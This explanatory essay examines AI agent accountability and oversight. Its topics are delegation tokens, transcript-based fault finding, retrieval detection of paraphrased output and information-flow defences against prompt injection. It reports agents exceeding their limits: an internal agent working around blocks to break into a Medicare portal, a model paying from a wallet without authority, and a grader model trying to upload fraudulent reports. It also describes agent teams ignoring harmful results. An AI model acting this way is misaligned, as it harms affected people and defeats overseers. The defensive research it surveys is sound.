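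An identity check doesn't show a company what the same person does elsewhere. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. Later that year, OpenAI confirmed that a group it had disrupted was one Anthropic had recently flagged, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). By April 2026, companies were also using the Forum to share information about the distillation disputes, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026).

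Such warnings help companies recognise a known group or method, but they don't help them piece together a task that passes between models. To do that, companies would have to compare live traffic. The Frontier Model Forum says unclear law about what companies may share already holds back more modest efforts. The US government's AI Action Plan proposes a centre for sharing AI security information, but *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that the plan covers critical industries that use AI, not the companies that develop frontier models.

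### Privacy and open-weight models

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, so a system that connects all their conversations would hold a detailed record of their lives. Governments can also demand stored data. Anthropic says US agencies can ask it to preserve a user's data and can use national security law to request the content of conversations.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that companies anonymise and aggregate incident reports and restrict who can see them. This works for general warnings, but matching parts of one task across companies is harder to do privately. Companies could exchange hashes, which reveal little about a request, but changing a single word produces a different hash. A list of numbers that represents the request's meaning would still match after rewording, but for the same reason it would reveal roughly what the user asked.

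The privacy objection therefore seems strong against pooling everyone's conversations, especially since even a small error rate would flag many innocent people. It is weaker against warnings about accounts that a company has already investigated. A checklist like Isak and Dressman's falls in between, because it can store a few ticks instead of full transcripts, although a tick beside a harmful capability is still sensitive information.

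Even if providers shared everything they saw with each other, they would miss work done on open-weight models. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer needs no account, sends no traffic to its developer and can leave out any filter. Providers can see only the parts of a task that go through their own services. As open models improve, people will need those services for fewer parts, so even a well-designed monitor will have fewer parts to link together.

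## Who can be held to account when one agent acts through another?

When one agent acts through another, the business at the end of the chain can usually identify only the last agent. A signed permission sent with the request can show who authorised it, but the reasons for a bad decision stay in different companies' logs.

Suppose a traveller asks her AI assistant to book a refundable hotel room in Lyon for two nights, for at most €300. The assistant passes the job to another company's AI travel agent and asks for a central room in Lyon for two nights, up to €300. The travel agent books a non-refundable room for €280 on its own company's card. When the traveller's plans change, the hotel refuses a refund. Its records list the travel company as the only customer, and the booking matches that company's order.

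The dispute raises three questions, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Answer in the example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the action? | The traveller, but only for a refundable room | Her conversation with the assistant |
| Which agent decided on it? | The assistant dropped the condition, and the travel agent chose the room | Two transcripts, one at each company |
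| Which model produced the command? | Whichever model the travel agent was running on | The logs of the travel company or its model provider |

We can learn little from the booking command, which contains only a hotel, two dates and a price. That is too little text to hold a watermark, and almost any model would have written the same thing. The assistant's rewording caused the problem, because it left out the one condition that mattered and kept nothing that connected the order to the traveller.

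### The confused deputy

The hotel accepted the order because the travel company was authorized to book rooms. Computer scientists call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which a trusted program uses its own authority to carry out someone else's request. Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write usage statistics in a protected folder that also held the billing records. A user without access to that folder told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system had checked only the compiler's permission, which was valid.

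The travel agent is in the same position as the compiler. If the hotel checks only whether the agent may book rooms, the check will always pass. The hotel needs to check whether the agent may book this room for this traveller, which it can't do unless her permission arrives with the order. Agents are also easier to confuse than compilers, because they take instructions in ordinary language and can mistake a sentence on a web page for a request from their user. Labels that track where information came from may reduce that risk inside one system, but the hotel still couldn't check what the traveller had permitted.

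### Can a transcript show which agent went wrong?

If both companies hand over their logs, an investigator can look for the step where the booking went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a model can find that step. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. In the hotel example, the decisive mistake is probably the assistant's message, since including the word "refundable" would have led the travel agent to another room.

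Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on real-world questions. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, nearly half an hour per failure, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of them. The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same errors in three ways. The table averages its results across automatically generated systems and a hand-built one, with and without GPT-4o being given the correct answer to the original question.

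| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half of the log that holds the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, therefore come from two different methods. A model that reads the whole log can compare the agents but tends to lose track of the exact step. When answers within five steps of the correct one were accepted, this method was right 43% of the time on the hand-built system, which could at least shorten a human's search. Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer, and in the longest group, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

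GPT-4o is old, but two stronger reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not consistently beat it. The newer models in *Auditing Failure Attribution* found the right step about 60% of the time, but those records may have been easier, since even a simple text classifier did well on them.

That accuracy may be good enough for debugging. On the hand-built system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors, and a developer can act on that. The same accuracy is of little use to a traveller disputing one booking, because nobody should have to pay for a hotel room on evidence that is wrong four times in ten.

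These tests also gave the model the complete log. The travel company's log begins with the assistant's message, and the company's agent did what that message asked. An investigator who sees only that log can't find the decisive error, because the log never includes the word "refundable".

### When no agent owns the problem

Even with a complete log, there may be no single agent to blame. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

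No agent could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and the safety goal required the software to treat at least 27 of those at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, which is over the cost target. The researchers measured which goal the agents favored over about 30 runs per setting.

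Teams running on Mythos Preview built software that detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so more capable models don't always make worse teams.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the effect psychologists describe when bystanders each assume that someone else will help. Agents in teams checked the finished system less often. When they saw a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can also cause harm.

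Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap on the sepsis task, and a group chat only partly closed it for two of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. A safety lead also makes accountability clearer. Without one, an investigator may read the transcripts of all nine agents and find that each completed its assigned work. Under the earliest-error rule, the blame might then fall on the project manager's division of the work, mainly because it came first.

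The traveller's two agents don't share a project manager, but their companies could agree by contract which of them must confirm the refund terms with the customer. That might settle more disputes than interpreting the transcripts better would.

### Permissions that travel with the request

Side records, such as an identifier for the agent, offer another way to answer the three questions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as one chat session. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching identifiers to selected outputs, including purchases. An identifier could link a purchase to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it.

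*AICID* (2026), a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, shows what such a record might hold. Each entry lists the agent's name and type, its base model and version, its human operator and its published work. But a public profile can't show that the operator approved a particular action. The listed model may also not be the one that took the disputed action, for example if the operator sends simple steps to a cheaper model.

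Authorisation therefore needs a record for each task. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that it has permission for the specific action. This can work in a similar way to giving a calendar app access to a user's appointments. A server that the user trusts issues an *access token*, which is data that shows other services what the app may do.

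An existing internet standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (2020), extends this to chains. An agent can swap its token for a new one that names both the user and the agent now acting. If the hotel booking used such tokens and signed web requests, it would go like this:

1. The traveller approves one refundable room in Lyon, for at most €300, with the permission expiring at midnight.
2. The server gives the assistant a token that names the traveller as the user and the assistant as the acting agent.
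3. The assistant swaps it for a token that names the traveller as the user, the travel agent as the acting agent and the assistant as the previous one.
4. The travel agent sends the hotel its order with this token and signs the request with its own private key.
5. The hotel checks the signature, the expiry time and the terms, and stores them with the booking.

The hotel would now refuse to book the non-refundable room, even though the assistant's message never mentioned refunds. The condition still applies because it is sent in the token, separately from the text that the assistant reworded.

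Permissions should also shrink, or at least not grow, with each swap. If P₁ is everything the traveller allowed, P₂ what the assistant may do and P₃ what the travel agent may do, the rule is

P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

The travel agent then can't raise the limit to €400, even if the assistant asks it to. Token exchange doesn't guarantee this by itself, so the server has to enforce the rule. Under the standard, recipients should also treat earlier agents in the chain as information only and base access decisions on the user and the current agent. The hotel could see that the assistant was involved but would not have to vet it.

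A token can enforce only conditions that software can check, such as a price limit or a refund requirement. A wish for "somewhere quiet" has to stay in ordinary language, where each agent may reword or drop it. The token also doesn't show why the travel agent preferred one hotel to another, or which model wrote the order.

Spending limits can fail when agents act at the same time. If the assistant asks two travel agents for offers and both book at once, each stays within €300 but the traveller owes up to €600. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that avoids this. Before an agent acts, the system reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit, then issues a single-use credential. The protocol looks up an AI agent's authority in the same company record that sets out what human staff may approve.

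### Standards and products in late 2026

The signature in step 4 has a 2024 standard, HTTP Message Signatures. The sender signs chosen parts of a web request, such as its destination and time, and the recipient checks the signature with the sender's public key. In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, began work on using such signatures to identify bots and agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent started signing its requests that year.

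*Provable Authority* lists three industry protocols for payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's approval as a signed mandate, ties it to the contents of the transaction with a hash, and returns a receipt. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises how agents check out. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant verify which agent it is dealing with. Verifying the agent's identity would not have helped the hotel much, because it already knew the travel company had placed the order. A mandate would have shown that the traveller wanted a refundable room.

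Researchers have proposed additions to Google's protocol because an agent might reuse a mandate or apply it in the wrong context when many requests run at once. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper sets no requirements, but NIST asked for comments on a possible demonstration project that would build on existing standards such as OAuth. Companies can already identify a single agent to a merchant, but permissions that narrow as they pass between several companies' agents still appear to be mostly a proposal.

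### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. This case is simpler than the hotel booking because it involved only one agent, and it shows how much accountability depends on who holds the records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

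OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said at a *Press conference* (2026) in New York that the agent had looked for ways around repeated blocks, read public and non-public files, and written files to the server. At that point there was no evidence that it had affected any individual.

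| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
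| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it |

OpenAI's own record of the run first tied the break-in to the agent. Services Australia heard about the break-in 83 days after it happened. Its technicians then confirmed the vulnerability, which shows that somebody could have broken in, but not that OpenAI's agent did. At the press conference, a journalist asked whether a state actor might be behind the incident, and the server's files could hardly have settled that without OpenAI's records.

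The server could still provide an independent check. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had created a small test file and read it back. If the file's contents and creation time match OpenAI's log, that is strong evidence, because neither side controlled both records. Albanese said the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was helping with a forensic investigation.

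OpenAI's account answers the three questions fairly well. Its research team authorised the research but not the break-in, one agent decided to get around the blocks, and that agent ran on an internal OpenAI model. But at the end of September, the government had not yet determined who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, spoke at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

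The company under investigation holds most of this evidence, which is an obvious weakness. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no sign that the agent had accessed credentials, but iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts this. Outsiders can't resolve such a conflict from summaries, so the investigators need the raw logs. OpenAI did report a breach that the agency had apparently not noticed, and it offered the agency supporting evidence.

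Delegation tokens would not have stopped the agent. Exploiting the vulnerability required no account or password, so the portal would never have checked for a token. A signature on each request could have helped if the server had stored it, because the agency could then have traced the requests to OpenAI without waiting for an email. But somebody at the agency would still have had to notice the intrusion.

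The long delay was not unusual. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by 16 October, most of which happened in May or June and were not discovered or disclosed until months later. Some of OpenAI's accounts draw on the agents' chains of thought, in which the agents questioned whether they had permission. A token or signature would not record such doubts. In another case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. Separate software should therefore keep the logs, so investigators don't have to rely on an agent's own account.

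Australia's government is expected to require companies to report rogue agents. Without such a rule, a company that has the only good evidence of a rogue agent can choose when to disclose it, and identifiers can't prevent that.

### Objections to identifying agents

Privacy is the most serious objection. If the traveller's assistant shows the same identifier to every business, those businesses could combine their records and follow her from the hotel to the pharmacy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

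Much of this risk is avoidable. According to *Visibility into AI Agents*, an identifier can be visible only to certain parties, or show only that some agent took part. The server could also give each business a different identifier for the same traveller and keep the key that links them, so that an investigator with legal authority could still trace a disputed booking. The hotel needs proof of a valid permission and someone to contact if things go wrong, but it may not need to know the traveller's other purchases or even her assistant's name. But the server's operator would hold records as sensitive as those of a provider that monitors whole accounts.

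If someone steals an identifier or token, records based on it point to the wrong person. Agents can misuse credentials too. Forlini describes an OpenAI model that found a funded cryptocurrency wallet during a test in June and made a payment from it without permission, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The payment went through, so the transaction record alone would have suggested that the wallet's owner had approved it.

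Designers can limit the damage from thefts they don't prevent. If a token works only with the travel agent's private key, a stolen copy of the token is useless without that key. If a thief has both, a short lifetime, a single use and a €300 limit restrict what the thief can do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that these measures don't help if someone compromises the authority that vouches for the keys. A valid signature is therefore good evidence of which key signed a request, but somebody still has to establish who controlled the key.

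Some agents won't identify themselves. A person can run an open-weight model through an ordinary browser, and its requests may look much like a human's. Chan argues that businesses and other key actors could create demand for identifiers, for example because they want to know who they are dealing with before a financial transaction. A hotel could refuse unidentified agents or require payment in advance, which would give most commercial agents a reason to identify themselves.

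Commercial providers can also sign every request at the edge of their own network, where the agent can't prevent it. That would probably have covered an agent like the one in the Medicare case, if OpenAI signed requests from training and evaluation runs as well as from its products. It wouldn't cover agents running on private computers. A public statistics portal is meant to serve anonymous visitors, so it can't turn an agent away just for being anonymous.

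## Which oversight designs still work with a rewriter in the middle?

The designs that work best with a rewriter in the middle use either evidence that a faithful rewrite has to keep or a record that the rewriter never handles. To judge any design, it helps to ask what evidence it uses, whether a faithful rewrite must preserve that evidence, and who has to cooperate.

A rewriter can erase Claude's watermark, and only Anthropic can test for it. The wrong notice period in the advice to the tenant remains after rewriting, and any lawyer with the contract can find it, but it doesn't show which model made the mistake. The newspaper therefore needs another way to trace the text.

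### Searching a provider's stored outputs

A provider that keeps its model's answers can compare a suspicious text with them. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed this as an answer to paraphrasing:

1. The provider stores every output, along with a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Someone submits a text, and the provider converts it into a list of the same kind.
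3. The provider finds the most similar stored output and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

If y′ is the list for the submitted text and yᵢ the list for a stored output, the score is

max over i of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

The provider compares the submitted text with its copy of the original. An unchanged copy gets a similarity score of 1, and a paraphrase usually scores somewhat less. The submitted text doesn't need a watermark, because the provider's copy serves as the evidence.

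In one test, Krishna and colleagues used the paraphrasing model Dipper to heavily reword answers by GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. They then searched for the originals among 3,000 stored answers from GPT-2 XL, and again among 9,000 answers from three models to the same questions. The table shows how many reworded answers each method detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Method | 3,000 stored answers | 9,000 stored answers |
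|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | 87.7% | 75.4% |
| Search by shared words | 97.8% | 95.2% |
| Green-list watermark, no search | 55.8% | – |

The search by shared words used BM25, a standard formula that gives rare words extra weight. It beat the search by meaning, so the best result depended partly on surface wording. A paraphrase of rental advice probably still contains "notice period" and the street name, which BM25 can match even if the rest of the text has changed. A Polish translation would share few words with the original, so the provider would have to search by meaning.

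When Krishna and colleagues increased the database from 1 million to 15 million outputs, detection of paraphrased book passages fell only from 98.3% to 97.3%. For Wikipedia-style text it fell from 90.0% to 80.4%, perhaps because encyclopedia articles have more phrasing in common. If detection of Wikipedia-style text kept falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in database size, it would be about 63% with 2 billion outputs, roughly one for each monthly visit to ChatGPT in 2023. Only a provider has enough stored text to check this estimate.

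Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT produced about 5 terabytes of output a month in 2023, which fits on a portable hard disk. Searching a month of output would have taken about 130 seconds on a laptop.

### Innocent matches

A larger database also gives an innocent text more chances to resemble something in it. If each comparison has a probability p of a false match, and the provider makes N independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false match is

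1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each comparison has a one in 100 million chance of a false match, about 9.5% of unrelated texts would match at least one of 10 million stored outputs. With a billion stored outputs, nearly all unrelated texts would. To limit false matches to 1% of unrelated texts at that size, the provider would need a false match chance of about one in 100 billion per comparison, and the stricter threshold would miss more paraphrases.

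Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting the search to the period when the model probably wrote the text. If the 10 million outputs cover 30 days and the newspaper knows which day the tenant asked, the 9.5% falls to about 0.3%. But real comparisons aren't independent. Many tenants ask about notice periods, so an innocent text on that subject would match far more often than the average text.

The false positive rate in these tests was also measured on human writing. If another company's model had answered the tenant's question without seeing Claude's reply, its answer might resemble Claude's more closely than a person's would. A match therefore shows that Claude gave someone a similar answer, but not that this text came from Claude.

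Short texts are difficult for the same reason. The search found fewer than 25% of paraphrases that were only 20 tokens long, and its performance began to level off at about 50 tokens. Models also recite famous texts such as the Gettysburg Address, so a search could attribute Lincoln's words to a chatbot. Krishna and colleagues recommend also searching the model's training data to identify such passages.

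In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, search did at least as well as watermarking on machine paraphrases but worse when a short piece of copied text was inside a longer document. According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of search by 75%, but it is unclear whether the texts kept their meaning. If they didn't, some of the missed matches were correct, because the original content was gone.

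### Searching without the full log

Later designs try to manage with fewer records. He, Ataee Tarzanagh and colleagues (2024), in *SEFD*, combine a small pool of known AI texts with an ordinary AI-text detector. The design suits forums and question-and-answer sites, where posts arrive in order and the software can update the pool as it goes. It multiplies the detector's score by a factor that depends on s, the similarity to the closest text in the pool:

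1 / (1 + 10^(−λ₁) − s)^(1/λ₂)

The settings λ₁ and λ₂ control how much the similarity counts. If both are 2, the factor is 10 for an exact match, about 3 for a similarity of 0.9 and 1.4 for 0.5. A close match can thus outweigh a low detector score, but when the match is poor, the decision depends mostly on the detector's score. The drawback is that if the software adds a human post to the pool by mistake, it may later flag other human posts that resemble it.

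*SearchLLM* (Nguyen-Son, Dao and Zettsu, 2026) searches the public web instead of a provider's log. When it finds a likely source, it has a model paraphrase that source and checks whether the suspicious text is closer to the paraphrase than to the source. If so, a model probably reworded the source. For Wikipedia text paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini, this raised the AUROC of an existing detector from 0.64 to 0.91. In that comparison, the method used the same model that had written the suspicious text, but a real investigator may not know which model that was. The method also requires a published original, and Claude's reply to the tenant was never public.

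A provider's log therefore remains the best place to look, but keeping and searching it raises privacy problems. For example, a landlord who suspects that a tenant is planning to leave could write the advice a chatbot would probably give about the tenant's contract and submit it to the search service. A match would suggest that someone had asked for that advice. Krishna and colleagues propose restricting the service to trusted users such as teachers, limiting the number of searches and returning only a yes or no. These measures would make such searches harder, but the provider would still have to keep private conversations for as long as anyone might want to trace them. The log also misses text from other companies' models and from open-weight models.

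### Labels that follow information

Inside a single system, software can record where information came from as a model uses it. This helps protect agents from *prompt injection*, which is when somebody plants instructions in an email or web page. A filter, by contrast, has to recognise these instructions by their content, which is harder if another model has summarised the page.

*Information-flow control* doesn't depend on the content. Software outside the model attaches labels to each piece of data, and whatever the model produces inherits the labels of everything it read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds:

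- An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted.
- A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. Anything derived from two documents is open only to people who may read both.

If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, the readers of a joint summary are

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The software computes these labels from what the model read, not from what it wrote, so a paraphrase, translation or one-sentence summary of a confidential report has the same restrictions as the report.

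### How CaMeL and FIDES use labels

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, combines labels with a strict separation between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the design:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see any untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
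3. If the plan needs a detail from an untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores that detail with a tag that records its sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of policies.

Suppose the traveller asks her assistant to pay a hotel's invoice, and somebody has hidden an instruction in the invoice to forward her emails. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but it can't send anything, and the plan has no step for forwarding emails. The invoice could still contain the wrong account number, but that number would be tagged as untrusted, so a policy that allows payments only to trusted accounts would block the payment.

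Without such a policy, the payment would go through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an email. The address correctly keeps its untrusted label, but the policy checks only the subject and body, so the software sends the message.

CaMeL's separation of the two models works even without policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL without policy enforcement on the Slack messaging tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads. CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks.

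However, CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. It would struggle with a request to carry out the tasks listed in an email, because the privileged model can't read the list. FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, is more flexible. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner then has three options:

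- It can pass the variable to a tool unread, for example to forward an email.
- It can have an isolated model answer a question about the text or summarise it.
- It can open the variable, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policies may block later actions.

Designers can limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no. If the planner uses that model to check whether an email contains a meeting request, the reply carries at most one bit, which is far too little to pass on a hidden instruction. A policy can reasonably let the planner act on that bit, although a malicious email could still make the answer wrong.

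Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four AgentDojo settings, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The last column is the simple average of the four completion rates when there was no attack.

| Planner | Policies enforced | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0 | 42% |
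| FIDES | No | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 50% |

The zeros are impressive, but the test favoured FIDES. The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come from a field they had wrongly trusted. They also excluded attacks that changed text without affecting the agent's actions or leaking anything. For example, if a malicious email causes the isolated model to write an empty summary, FIDES can still send that summary to the right person.

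### What labels cost

With its policies on, FIDES completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary planner with no policies. Better models reduce the loss. With o1 instead of GPT-4o, FIDES's advantage over an ordinary planner with policies grew from 8 to 16 points, mainly because o1 made better use of the variables. CaMeL is also much slower than a simple filter, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because it may have to write a program, fix errors in it and make extra calls to the quarantined model.

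Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to labels, because they assume the labelled agent gets no human help, while an unprotected agent would in practice need a person to approve its risky steps. This is a good argument for companies that require approval, but it is less relevant to users who let their agents run unattended.

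Labels also tend to spread until they cover nearly everything, a problem known as *label creep*. Suppose 5% of a company's documents are confidential and an agent reads 20 of them at random. The probability that it has read at least one confidential document is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Once it has, everything it writes is labeled confidential, even text unrelated to that document. In the example from *The LLMbda Calculus*, adding the email to a queue made its trusted subject and body untrusted too, because the software combined all the labels inside the message.

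Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread through teams of agents in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They compared networks on tasks of 20 tool calls and measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Labels spread least when agents could pass information directly to the agent that needed it. When four calls introduced sensitive data, routing everything through one coordinator raised the affected share by about five percentage points.

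Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, as did spreading the work over more agents. But more agents need more connections, which somebody has to monitor. Even the best network could not prevent label creep. The simulation used no language models and never removed a label, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in a real company.

Removing labels safely is the harder problem. The simplest method is for a person to decide that a particular document is harmless. Costa and colleagues describe an automated alternative from earlier research. It identifies the inputs that influenced an answer and has the model write the answer again from those inputs alone, so the new answer needs only their labels.

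*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs flow into each tool call and drops the labels of the others. On AgentDojo, it removed 50% of the label creep with a miss rate of 3.9% per episode, and no attack got past its integrity policy. This is useful, but a method that sometimes misses a flow can't give the guarantee that made labels attractive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests a compromise in which labels record how much information an output carries about each input.

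Labels can also help a monitor that does read the text. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), software tracks every private record that may have influenced an agent's message, and a checker compares the message with those records before it is sent. An ordinary filter might pass "our oldest customer in Lyon is behind on her payments", but a checker that has the customer's file can identify her even though the message doesn't name her.

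All these labels depend on software that keeps and enforces them. If an employee copies a summary into another company's chatbot, the label stays behind, as signed metadata would. Labels also track data more reliably than decisions. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider may learn something from seeing the order of an agent's actions. If an agent reads a medical file and then books an appointment with a cancer specialist, the booking can reveal the diagnosis even if no word from the file leaves the system.

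### Permissions and sandboxes

An overseer can also check what an agent does instead of what it writes. If the coding agent had been permitted to delete only temporary files, it could not have deleted the orders table, whether or not anyone read its reasoning.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which takes a coding agent's permissions from a trusted policy before the agent reads any untrusted text, then checks them again at each action. A planted instruction can change what the agent tries to do, but it can't give the agent new permissions, however it is worded.

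Permissions are less helpful when an agent needs something dangerous to do its job. An agent that publishes a website may need permission to read the web server's password. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), the system must then ensure that the password goes only to that server, which is a task for information-flow labels. Permissions and labels therefore work best together.

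A *sandbox* runs an agent in an isolated environment. By default, OpenAI's Codex can't reach the network or files outside its sandbox, and Claude Code can only read files until the user allows it to write, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). But a sandbox controls only what crosses its boundary. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that a leak can pass from one permitted operation to another. An agent allowed to read the salary list and edit the staff newsletter can copy salaries into the newsletter without leaving the sandbox.

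### Testing results and approving actions

Tests can show what an action did, whatever the agent reports. Before an agent deletes a table, software could check that a recent backup exists and can be restored. Afterwards, it could check that customers can still place orders. In the CapScope experiments, the researchers inspected the file system to see whether an attack had taken effect, so an agent's claim to have refused would not have affected the result.

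A test covers only what somebody thought to check, and an agent can learn to pass it by cheating, as the small model did in the study by Anwar and colleagues. The agent that wrote the code should therefore not be able to edit the tests.

Consequential actions may also need a person's approval. Kolluri and colleagues note that GitHub's Copilot Chat can read files by itself in the Visual Studio Code editor but asks the user before using other tools. Frequent requests cause fatigue, and people may start approving them without reading. To measure this burden, Kolluri and colleagues counted how many actions in successfully completed tasks would need approval. A basic label system reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks, because only actions that its policies could not clear needed approval.

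Prudentia, an agent that plans its actions around the policies, reduced approvals further, by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. It can ask the user to approve data instead of actions. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten steps. That saves time but makes the single approval riskier, because a user who overlooks an instruction planted in the email approves that too. The experiments assumed that users would approve every necessary step in a harmless task, so they measured how often the agent asks for approval, not how well users decide.

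An approval step can reintroduce a rewriter if the agent writes its own request. The user may see "remove unused data" when the command deletes the orders table. The software should show the command itself, along with facts the agent didn't write, such as the size of the table, the date of its last entry and whether a backup exists. The user would then have a fair chance of noticing that the table is still in use.

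Checks on actions can't show why an agent acted. A deletion based on a guess looks the same as one based on careful research, and if the table was unused, both pass every test. But an agent that guesses will eventually guess wrong. These checks also do little about harm from words alone. Claude's advice to the tenant involved no tool call, password or file, so there was no action to block.

### How the designs compare

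The table compares these three designs with the ones from earlier sections. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports worse results for surface watermarks than the earlier tests did. Paraphrasing removed every green-list and Unigram watermark that the detectors had found, and a detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts that had never been watermarked. The watermarks were weak even before paraphrasing, when the detectors found only 30% of the green-list ones and 17% of the Unigram ones.

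| Design | Evidence it reads | After a faithful rewrite | Who must cooperate | Main failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface watermark | Word choices or pixels | Mostly gone | The first model's provider | Ordinary paraphrase | Little computing, but a detector for each provider |
| Meaning-based watermark | Meanings of sentences | Often detectable | The first model's provider | Summaries, and answers with little room for variation | Dozens of candidates per sentence |
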